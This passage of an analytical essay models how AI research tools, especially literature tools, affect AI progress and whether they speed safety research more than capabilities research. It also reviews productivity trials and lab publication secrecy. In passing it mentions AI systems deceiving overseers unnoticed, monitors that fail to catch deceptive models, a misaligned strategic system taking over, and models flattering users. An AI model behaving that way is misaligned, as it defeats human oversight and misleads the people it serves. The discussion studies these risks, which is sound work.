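The forecasters say that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Its dates also depend on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this dependence because changing one number, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model does not use that number, but it also does not separate taste from engineering, so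 it cannot be used to estimate the effect of a tool that improved only taste.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems, which do only part of the research, already meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and split e into how much better software raises the index and how much each point on the index raises research input.

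They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on models that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress would then sustain itself if each point raised research input by about 15 percent.

For comparison, they use the poll in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude multiplied their output by four. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and labour is only part of research input. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

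The gap is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when post-training and other later stages are counted. With the same growth in research input, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would pass but the more cautious 4 percent would not. The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. If the first 12 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would be worth about 19 percent.

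They also outline a calculation that does not depend on researchers' opinions of their own speed. It multiplies the percentage increase in AI researchers that each point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. A 2023 study implies that each point is worth an increase of 15 to 30 percent. At 30 percent, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the 15 percent threshold, and at 15 percent it would have to take up all of it. Laboratories do not publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

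In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They still cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain number is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also the number that matters most for research tools.

### Where literature tools enter the equations

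None of these models has a separate term for reading or for research synthesis. A literature tool could enter in four places.

| What the tool improves | Where it enters | Who includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | L | All of them |
| Choice of experiments | K, or all of R | AI Futures Project, as research taste |
| Duplication between teams | λ | Whitfill and Wu, Chan and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden, as losses from parallel work |
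| Spread of ideas between developers | A of each developer | None as a separate effect |

Time saved on reading raises L, and the earlier table shows its effect. Choosing experiments well makes compute more productive. If a search helps a team avoid one wasted run in ten, the same compute does 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as much useful work. At equal weights this raises research input by about 5 percent for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If the team also saves the work of preparing and interpreting the wasted run, labour becomes more productive by the same factor and the gain is 11 percent.

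A literature tool could also affect a number in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, which represents how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small experiments. If a team can trust tests at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one frontier experiment. Whitfill and Wu treat this number as fixed, in which case it does not change the conditions for an explosion. A tool that collected published evidence on which small results hold up at scale could raise it, but it would have to keep rising as AI improved to sustain an acceleration.

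Less duplication would raise λ, the exponent on research input, and the effect would grow with that input. With today's input set at 1, raising λ from 0.70 to 0.75 makes no difference at first, but once input has grown tenfold, progress is 5.6 times as fast as today instead of 5.0 times. A searchable record of what each agent or researcher has tried would therefore help a company running thousands of agents more than one with fifty researchers. The published models leave out this gain because they treat λ as a constant.

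Whitfill and Wu give each company its own A, which improves only through that company's research. In practice, trailing developers also copy the leaders. A simple extension could assume that a trailing developer closes some fraction of the gap every month, so that its lag settles where copying balances the leader's advance. Copying 10 percent faster would then shorten a four-month lag by about 11 days. Faster copying would not move the frontier unless the leaders also borrowed more from the developers behind them. Chan and colleagues discuss the spread of capabilities as a check on the power of any one developer, but their equation has only one A.

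### The moving bottleneck

The models support sceptics' claim that partial automation moves the bottleneck, but they do not imply that moving it gains nothing. Sceptics argue that if agents read the papers and write the code, researchers will instead wait for experiments or for the few people who decide what to do next.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks that cannot easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. Better AI gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share that only people can do. In the strictest case, no task can replace another and automated tasks take no time. By Amdahl's law, research input is then one divided by the share of the work that still needs people, so research gets faster as that share falls.

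Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the human share falls. If each doubling of software quality cuts that share by a tenth, research input rises 1.11-fold per doubling, so e is about 0.15 and r would have to exceed 6.6 for progress to sustain itself. If each doubling halved the share, r would only have to exceed 1. This calculation accounts for the human bottleneck but not for limits on compute for training and experiments.

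The bottleneck can also be a part of the AI system that the tools do not help with. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose running cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts cost the same at the start, reducing one to zero halves the total and then the gains stop, a pattern they call a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses a similar idea, in which AI agents make the easiest improvements. An agent that finds published tricks for faster code, as in the llama.cpp project, could produce such a spurt, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

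The location of the bottleneck also affects which kind of literature tool is worth having. The table shows how much two modest tools increase research input, first with today's labour and then after coding agents have multiplied labour by ten. Compute and labour again have equal weight.

| Situation | Researchers 1.2 times as productive | One wasted run in ten avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Today's labour, σ = 0.5 | 9 percent | 5 percent |
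| Ten times the labour, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 percent | 10 percent |
| Ten times the labour, σ = 1 | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Ten times the labour, σ = 2 | 15 percent | 3 percent |

If compute and labour cannot easily replace each other, coding agents make time saved on reading nearly worthless and double the value of avoiding bad experiments. If labour can easily replace compute, saving time becomes the larger gain. The dispute over how easily labour can replace compute therefore hardly affects the value of a modest tool today, but it would matter a great deal once other tools had automated most of the work around it.

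The 10 percent gain also assumes that the tool can identify which run would be wasted. In the Stanford experiments, both experts and language models were only slightly better than chance at judging untested ideas. Finding a report that the same experiment failed at a similar scale does not require that judgement, so in these models it is the most plausible way for a literature tool to relieve a shortage of compute.

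## Arguments over whether safety research gains more

The growth models treat AI research as a single activity, so they cannot show whether a literature tool helps safety research more than capabilities research. In 2022, after Ought described Elicit on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether the team worried that it would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. The reader also thought Ought would have little control over how people used Elicit, and that others could easily copy a public product.

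Ought conceded that Elicit would contribute something to AI capabilities, but expected it to reduce the risk of catastrophe on balance. It hoped that making good reasoning easier would lead people to think more and better about the dangers of AI, and that Elicit's success would encourage other developers to adopt its step-by-step approach to building AI. Ought also argued that Elicit could greatly affect capabilities research only if it was extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety research too.

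That last step shows that both kinds of research would gain, but not which would gain more. Suppose Elicit makes safety research 10 percent faster and capabilities research 20 percent faster. By the time a given capability arrives, safety researchers will have done about 8 percent less work than they would have without Elicit. If a new version doubles both gains, to 20 and 40 percent, they will have done 14 percent less, so a more useful tool makes matters worse if it helps capabilities research more than safety research.

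Later developments have somewhat weakened the rest of the reply. OpenAI's deep-research agent learned from graded answers and reports, which is closer to the approach Ought hoped to displace, although some newer systems do leave plans and drafts that people can inspect. The reader also doubted that better planning tools would make people more careful, since important decision-makers seldom care enough even about predictable dangers such as pandemics.

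Ought had also planned to tilt the balance towards safety by supporting safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, and by favouring more altruistic people when choosing whom to work with. It admitted that it was not yet doing this very well, and added that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. Elicit turned into a for-profit company the next year, and has since become neither a capabilities tool nor a safety tool.

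Ought's most durable argument may be that Elicit would add little to capabilities compared with organisations that pursue them directly. This is reasonable for one small company, but it does not settle the question for literature tools as a group, which now include products from Google and OpenAI.

### How much safety research gets done in time

The amount to compare is the safety research that people finish before a given capability arrives, such as competent help with a biological weapon. Suppose the capability is T years away and safety researchers complete one unit of work a year. A tool that makes capabilities research c times as fast brings the date forward to T/c. If it also makes safety research s times as fast, safety researchers finish

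s × T/c

units instead of T. The tool therefore multiplies the finished safety work by s/c, the safety speed-up divided by the capabilities speed-up.

For example, suppose a tool makes researchers' labour 1.2 times as productive, and labour has a weight of 0.7 in safety research and 0.3 in capabilities research, with compute making up the rest. If labour can replace compute moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the growth models), each field speeds up by a factor of 1.2 raised to its labour weight, which is 1.14 for safety and 1.06 for capabilities. Safety researchers then finish 7.6 percent more work before a given capability arrives.

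Other protective work takes calendar time that researchers cannot shorten by reading faster. A legislature would pass laws no faster and would have 5.3 percent less time to do it. The same applies to treaty negotiations and to studies that have to follow a deployed system for a year. The table extends the example to larger gains in labour.

| Labour multiplied by | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Safety research finished in time | Calendar time available |
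|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 7.6 percent more | 5.3 percent less |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.23 | 32 percent more | 19 percent less |
| 10 | 5.01 | 2.00 | 151 percent more | 50 percent less |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much protection each kind of work provides. In the first row, if a percentage point of either kind counts in proportion to the share of protection it provides, the tool helps on balance only when safety research provides more than about 41 percent of the protection. Someone who thinks laws and international agreements matter most could accept every number in the table and still oppose the tool.

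The simple formula probably overstates the lost time because it assumes that the capabilities speed-up lasts until the capability arrives. In the growth models, a one-time gain fades. With research input tripling every year, a 5.6 percent gain would bring the capability forward by at most about 18 days, compared with almost two months under the simple formula for a capability three years away. Safety researchers would then finish nearly 12 percent more work. A tool that kept improving along with the models would bring the capability forward by more than this.

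### Why safety research might gain more

The weight of 0.7 for labour reflects a common belief that safety research depends more on thinking and less on compute. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny discuss how people might eventually hand safety research over to AI systems. They expect making such systems trustworthy and competent to benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra compute, than capabilities research does. If so, this work should become relatively easier as AI labour becomes plentiful.

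They expect this but offer no measurement. The interviews with AI researchers support the idea that compute limits AI progress, but none compared safety teams with other teams. Some safety research also needs a lot of compute. Testing whether a model behaves well over week-long tasks means running it through weeks of work many times. A small group outside the laboratories may run out of money for these tests while it still has many ideas to try.

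Safety research is also more conceptual than capabilities research. Ought saw this as an advantage, arguing that systems built from supervised steps can help with questions for which nobody has outcome data, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. A capabilities team can often settle a question with an experiment, while someone asking whether a future model would hide its goals has to compare arguments. A tool that laid out the assumptions behind each argument could save that person weeks.

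The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested reviewed the literature well but misjudged which results mattered. Conceptual researchers can therefore expect current tools to help more with finding and comparing arguments than with deciding which argument is right.

Safety research is scattered across papers, company documents, blogs and forums, so a good search should save more time there than in a field with a few standard conferences. For instance, the exchange between Ought and its reader took place in the comments under a forum post, which a general web agent could find but a tool that searches only an index of papers would miss.

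Some knowledge in AI safety is unwritten, so search engines can't find it. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 people in the field how AI might go wrong and what to do about it, because many ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at laboratories and shared offices. Capabilities research also has unwritten knowledge, such as how to keep a large cluster running, but a company's agents can recover some of it from code and error logs. Lunchtime conversations leave no such record.

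### Why safety research might gain less

The safety literature is much smaller, so a specialist may already know most of the relevant papers. A tool would then find less that is new to them, and fewer finished experiments. However, safety researchers study the same models as everyone else and also need much of the general machine-learning literature. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* also showed more disagreement about basic questions than an outsider might expect. A tool that compares positions is useful where people disagree, provided they have written their positions down.

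A more serious problem is that answers to safety questions are hard to check. Suppose a literature tool wrongly reports that a method for compressing a model's memory works for long texts. The capabilities team tries it, sees the accuracy fall and loses a day. If the tool wrongly reports that a monitor catches deceptive models, the safety team may install it and see no alarms, which is also what the team would see if the monitor worked and no model was deceptive. Safety researchers therefore have to check more of what the tool reports, which uses up some of the time the tool saved them.

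The ratio shows how much of the benefit safety researchers can lose without falling behind. With the weights above, if a tool makes capabilities researchers 20 percent more productive, safety research keeps pace as long as its researchers become at least 8 percent more productive. If they become only 5 percent more productive, they finish about 2 percent less work before the capability arrives. Depending on labour can therefore make up for a good deal of extra checking, but not an unlimited amount.

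Checking results may also become harder for capabilities teams. Once a model does well on most week-long tasks, measuring whether a change has improved it takes a week or more, unless the team finds a quicker test. Safety researchers have always had to rely on indirect tests, many of which take minutes or hours, because nobody can give a model enough power to take over and watch what it does. This argument does not apply to work on efficiency, where a team keeps a model's abilities constant and measures only its cost.

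The small number of safety researchers does not directly affect the comparison, because s and c are proportions. If 100 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers all become 10 percent faster, the ratio does not change. Numbers matter indirectly, because companies build tools for large markets and laboratories automate profitable work first. Anthropic's compute figures for one week of July 2026 suggest that safety research gains more, since they imply that AI drove roughly twice as large a share of the safety compute as of the rest. But this is thin evidence, because it covers one week at a company with an unusual interest in safety.

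Safety results can also speed up capabilities research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed to align models with what people want and which then made chatbots good enough to sell. If 10 percent of all capabilities progress came from safety results, the capabilities speed-up in the numerical example would rise only from 1.056 to 1.064, and safety researchers would still finish 6.8 percent more work in time. Ordinary spillover hardly matters, but rare results can have enormous effects that the average doesn't reflect. If a literature tool helped a safety team find another method as commercially useful as human feedback, that discovery could outweigh years of small gains.

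### Choosing what to speed up

Ought built a general-purpose tool and hoped that safety research would benefit. Others favor differential acceleration, which means speeding up protective work more than the work that creates the danger.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who work with Forethought, make the broadest case for speeding up AI tools that could improve safety. By existential security they mean safety from catastrophes that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. They want to accelerate tools that help people foresee problems or help groups reach agreements, as well as tools for particular dangers, such as automated research on alignment. Companies would eventually build many of these anyway. But if automated safety research is due two months after automated capabilities research, speeding it up by three months would make it arrive one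 month before.

They suggest collecting examples of good work to train models on, designing tests for the skills that matter, and persuading companies to reserve computing power for safety research. In a proposal directly relevant to literature tools, they suggest that researchers could save their working notes and conversations, which would make more of their field's unwritten knowledge available to AI systems. They acknowledge that a test designed to encourage one skill may improve others.

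Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, answer the objection that building such tools could bring dangerous AI closer. They think a tool for negotiating agreements is far enough from core AI research to have little effect on its pace. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from other AI work. Research tools can have a larger effect, because automating research in one field may help to automate it in another. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparation the world would lose if AI arrived sooner.

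Literature tools belong in this second group when AI researchers use them. The ratio measures the gain in safety research, and the lost calendar time is part of the downside, but neither shows how much a month of preparation is worth. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt leave that question open because people disagree about how harmful faster AI progress would be. They argue that speeding up a useful tool is easier than delaying a dangerous one, because one team can build a tool alone but a delay requires nearly everyone to cooperate.

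Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research have a more specific aim. They want AI systems to become able to do all safety work earlier, relative to when those systems reach more dangerous milestones. Otherwise people might have to wait to hand over the work until systems are more capable, and more likely to deceive their overseers without anyone noticing. Greenblatt and Stastny most want to improve AI systems' skills in research on messy conceptual questions and in strategic decisions where feedback is poor. They would rather not speed up dangerous milestones at all, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. In most circumstances, they see little reason to work on making AI systems more useful in general, because that would clearly accelerate AI progress.

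They also say that each more capable generation of AI needs extra research to keep it trustworthy, and they call this extra effort a tax. The tax could be close to zero if researchers find methods that keep working as models improve. It could also be ten times the effort that goes into capabilities, in which case 7.6 percent more safety research would fall far short. If the tax is somewhere in between, a modest literature tool might make a difference.

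In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai describes another use for better judgement in AI systems. A system that understood strategy well enough might conclude that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous for now, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, but he thinks strategy may be easier to teach because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy looks like and models can build on simpler planning skills. He expects companies to retrain any system that merely refuses to do capabilities research, so his plan is for the system to work with people and persuade them.

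Dai warns that the plan backfires if the system does not share human aims, since good strategy would help it take over. Several people who replied expected strategic skill to improve along with general ability anyway, which would leave little to gain from special effort. One added that many people already understand the danger of building superintelligence too soon but lack the power to coordinate everyone else.

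Opponents of accelerating such skills argue that they cannot be accelerated separately, because safety research and capabilities research need the same improvements. Today's models are poor at judging evidence, at messy conceptual questions, and at tasks without a clear right answer, and these weaknesses hold back an automated capabilities researcher too. Narrow methods also tend to find wider uses. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and the instruction to think step by step, which began as a way to get better answers from existing models, helped inspire today's reasoning models.

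Another concern for opponents is that faster progress leaves less time for every protective project, including those that AI helps least, such as campaigning for a pause or building ways to verify how countries use their chips. Better AI lobbyists would not make up for the lost time, because the companies that build AI would have the best ones. Opponents also doubt that a lack of research ability is what keeps people from handing safety research over to AI. A model can be an excellent researcher and still flatter or mislead its users, so making models trustworthy may help a handover as much as improving their research skills, with less risk of speeding up capabilities.

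Supporters sometimes reply that a small safety group cannot add much to an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But they also say that companies have neglected these skills and that the same group could improve them quickly. Both claims can be true only if the skills have little to do with capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Examples of researchers improving one skill in language models without improving anything else would strengthen the supporters' case considerably.

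Some of these objections hardly apply to literature tools. A tool that finds papers for a person needs less trust than a complete handover would, since the person can open the papers and check. Building a searchable collection of safety papers, forum discussions and failed experiments also doesn't require a better model. The collection would help safety researchers most, and capabilities teams already have good search tools for their own literature. The objections apply more to an agent trained to judge research ideas. If its judgement improved on safety questions, it would probably improve on others, and anyone could use the training method. The loss of time remains a problem for both, but it should be much smaller for the collection.

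### Whether safety results are easier to find

Literature tools help most when the relevant work is public. Companies have less reason to keep safety research from competitors, so it may gain more from these tools. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind clamped down on what their staff could publish and post online. Limits on posting affect safety research more than many other fields, because so much of its debate takes place in online posts.

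*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects what current and former staff have said about how much safety research AI companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought it published most of its research on existential risk. They may both be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and the misuse of models to make biological weapons. Steven Adler, who also used to work at OpenAI, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, but Gao had not experienced this resistance. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

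A prominent Anthropic researcher said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up. All of these accounts are personal impressions, and the Anthropic ones come from people who worked there at the time.

Companies can have commercial reasons to keep safety work private. A method that makes a model more reliable is a selling point, and a company that publishes a method but finds it too expensive to use invites criticism. According to the essay, more ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished work, above all the time it takes to write a good paper. Secrecy can also be legitimate. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse the model. Published descriptions of misbehaving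 AI may also end up in training data and teach later models that AI systems like them behave this way, though few people think this outweighs the benefits of publishing.

Results that help both safety and capabilities are the hardest to classify. For example, a method that stops a model from exploiting flaws in its scoring makes the model safer and more useful to customers. A commenter on the essay made the same point about scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. The commenter thought that it makes up much of the laboratories' safety research and is valuable enough for capabilities that companies probably don't want to publish it by default. If so, some of the most useful safety results are missing from the public record.

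Secrecy affects safety research more than capabilities research. A frontier laboratory's agents can search its private records, so its own capabilities research loses little when it stops publishing. Safety researchers outside the laboratory lose access to everything it withholds. Suppose a tool would make safety researchers 25 percent more productive if all the relevant safety work were public, and that this gain shrinks in proportion to the share that is not. Capabilities researchers at the laboratory become 20 percent more productive however much is public. If 80 percent of the safety work is public, safety researchers become 20 percent more productive and finish 7.6 percent more work in time, as before. If only 40 percent is public, they become 10 percent more productive and finish 1.2 percent more work in time.

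Withholding capabilities results can slow trailing developers, which gives safety researchers more time if the danger comes from those developers, but not if it comes from the frontier laboratory. If safety results are withheld, a trailing developer may release a model without a protection that a competitor had already worked out. Withholding results also leads separate teams to repeat each other's work, which uses up the labour that literature tools are supposed to save.

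Companies can share some results without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description does not mention methods for dealing with those threats. Private exchanges also do not help academic and non-profit researchers who depend on public sources.

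The essay proposes counting how many safety and non-safety papers each laboratory has published over time. That count would replace some of the anecdotes but would not show how much work stayed private. An auditor with access to internal research could estimate the share of safety and capabilities results that each company publishes, without revealing the results.

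## Measuring which kind of research speeds up more

AI tools favour safety research if they speed it up by a larger factor than they speed up capabilities research. Researchers could measure both speed-ups by timing work in each field with and without the tools, but they would first have to decide which projects belong to which field.

### Sorting research into two kinds

Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, counts as both safety and capabilities research, so a team's stated aim is not enough to classify the work.

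Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried a statistical test instead. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and combined the results into one capabilities score. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71 percent). Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, the general-ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

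| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 89 percent |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82 percent |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81 percent |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78 percent |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20 percent |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31 percent |
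| Not repeating the user's opinions (sycophancy) | −67 percent |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 percent |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified, calibration error correlated only weakly with general ability, but the Brier score correlated at 95.5 percent because it also rewards accuracy.

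The test classifies benchmarks, not research projects. A technique might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability rise together across models. The test also can't classify work that has no established benchmark, such as research on how models work internally. The models date from 2024, so the correlations may have changed.

For individual projects, the obvious solution is to test whether a technique makes a fixed model safer without improving its general ability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this test, because researchers in earlier work on image recognition drifted away from measures that controlled for capability. A trial's organisers could enforce it, but only for projects that produce a technique.

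Some projects belong to both safety and capabilities research, and how researchers classify them can change the result. Suppose a laboratory has 40 safety projects, 40 capabilities projects and 20 that are both, and AI makes them 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 times as fast, respectively. If the 20 mixed projects count as safety, both fields average 1.2. If they count as capabilities, safety averages 1.1 and capabilities 1.27. Studies that compare the two fields should therefore report mixed projects separately.

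### Four ways to measure the gap

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness in a comparison of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on matched tasks | How much time AI saves on each kind of task | Expensive, and people who dislike working without AI stay away |
| Usage logs sorted by purpose | How much each field uses AI, and for what | Heavy use does not prove a large gain |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people in each field feel | People misjudge their own speed |
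| Publication data | How each field's output changes | Funding, hiring and secrecy also change the count |

Only a controlled trial compares work done with AI to similar work done without it. The best model for such a trial is one that METR ran with programmers.

### METR's trial of programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

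The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so using AI to write longer code or split the work into smaller pieces could not make them look more productive. The projects' usual reviewers checked most of the results, which discouraged careless work.

The developers' tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 percent. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent.

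To get the 19 percent figure, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's estimate of the time without AI. The change in time is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for differences in difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so a simple comparison of averages would have given a 34 percent slowdown.

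The team also recorded developers' screens and labelled 74 of the recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, but spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Similarly, researchers who use literature tools may spend much of the time they save checking citations.

These results come from early-2025 tools and from people who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues say AI might help much more in unfamiliar code. Literature tools, too, probably help newcomers to a field more than specialists, so a trial with only senior researchers would miss much of the benefit.

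### Why the second trial was harder to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so the true change for either group could be zero.

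METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

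*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6 percent speed-up overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. In the first trial, AI also caused no slowdown on the tasks developers expected it to help most. These results support METR's suspicion that developers held back tasks where AI would have saved more time.

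In a trial comparing safety and capabilities research, refusals would matter most if they were more common in one field. If capabilities researchers rely more heavily on agents, more of them would decline to take part or hold back their best tasks. The trial would then underestimate the capabilities speed-up more than the safety speed-up, and safety research would wrongly appear to gain more.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks. Researchers at Google had already tried a fixed task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex assignment and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval. A fixed task prevents participants from holding back the work that suits AI best. But the result depends on the task chosen,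 and no single task represents a whole research field.

### How large a decisive trial would have to be

A trial that compares the two fields needs four groups of tasks: safety with AI, safety without it, capabilities with AI, and capabilities without it. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If one field's speed-up is 10 percent larger than the other's, the number of tasks in each group is

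n = 4 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log 1.1)²

Here log is the natural logarithm and σ is the standard deviation of log completion time among tasks in the same group. The 4 reflects the uncertainty in all four group averages. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. If σ is 0.8, each group needs about 2,200 tasks.

METR's first trial gives a more realistic σ of about 0.62 after correcting for difficulty. This is the value implied by its 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent, with 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other. Roughly two thirds of tasks would then take between about half and twice the expected time.

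| Gap between the two speed-ups | Tasks per group, σ = 0.62 | Tasks per group, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 8,400 |
| 10 percent | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 20 percent | 360 | 600 |
| 50 percent | 70 | 120 |

Detecting a 10 percent gap would therefore take about 5,200 tasks, more than 20 times as many as in METR's first trial. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, pay alone would come to about $1.6 million. METR's second trial had about 800 tasks. If half of them had been safety research, it could have reliably detected only a gap of 28 percent or more.

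Two-hour tasks are also unusually short for research. If each task took a week, 5,200 of them would take about 100 person-years. The effect of literature tools alone would be even harder to detect, because every group would keep its coding agents and only the search tool would differ. If the search tool produced a 5 percent gap, the trial would need about 20,000 tasks.

Matching tasks between the two fields also leaves out differences in their mix of work. An organiser might pair a test for deceptive answers with a test for mathematical ability, since both involve similar programming. This would show whether AI helps less with safety tasks than with similar tasks in the other field. But part of the expected advantage for safety comes from comparing more arguments and running fewer large experiments. Measuring a whole field's speed-up requires a representative sample of its tasks, even if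 the two fields' samples differ.

Task times also don't account for computing power. In the earlier example where safety researchers finished 7.6 percent more work in time, the tool made both kinds of researcher 1.2 times as productive. The whole advantage came from safety research depending more on labour. A trial of task times would have shown no gap, so the results of such trials need to be combined with estimates of how much each field depends on labour.

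Finally, someone has to judge the quality of the work. The developers in METR's trial could rely on reviewers who knew the project, but a wrong conclusion about whether a model deceives people may go unnoticed for months. If AI makes such mistakes more common, a trial that measures only time will count faster but wrong work as a gain.

### Cheaper measurements

Surveys cost much less than trials, but METR's first trial gives reason to be cautious about self-reported speedups. The developers estimated that they had saved 20 percent of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked about 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

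A survey could still measure the gap between two fields correctly if researchers in both overestimated their gains by the same factor, because the factor would cancel out. But safety researchers might overestimate their gains more, because errors are harder to notice in safety research.

Surveys also need many respondents. If 65 safety researchers and 65 others estimated their speed-up, and their answers varied as much as METR's task times, the survey could reliably detect a gap between the groups only if it were about 35 percent or larger. Whether the survey asks about speed or value matters too. In METR's early-2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

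Work records avoid the problem of self-reports. Epoch AI analysed changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours. Researchers could apply this method to the code of safety and capabilities teams, although the estimates come from AI models and many of the changes might not have been worth making by hand.

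Estimating research speedup from code output requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. He calls this his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Repeating the calculation for safety and capabilities teams would require estimating how much of each team's work is coding.

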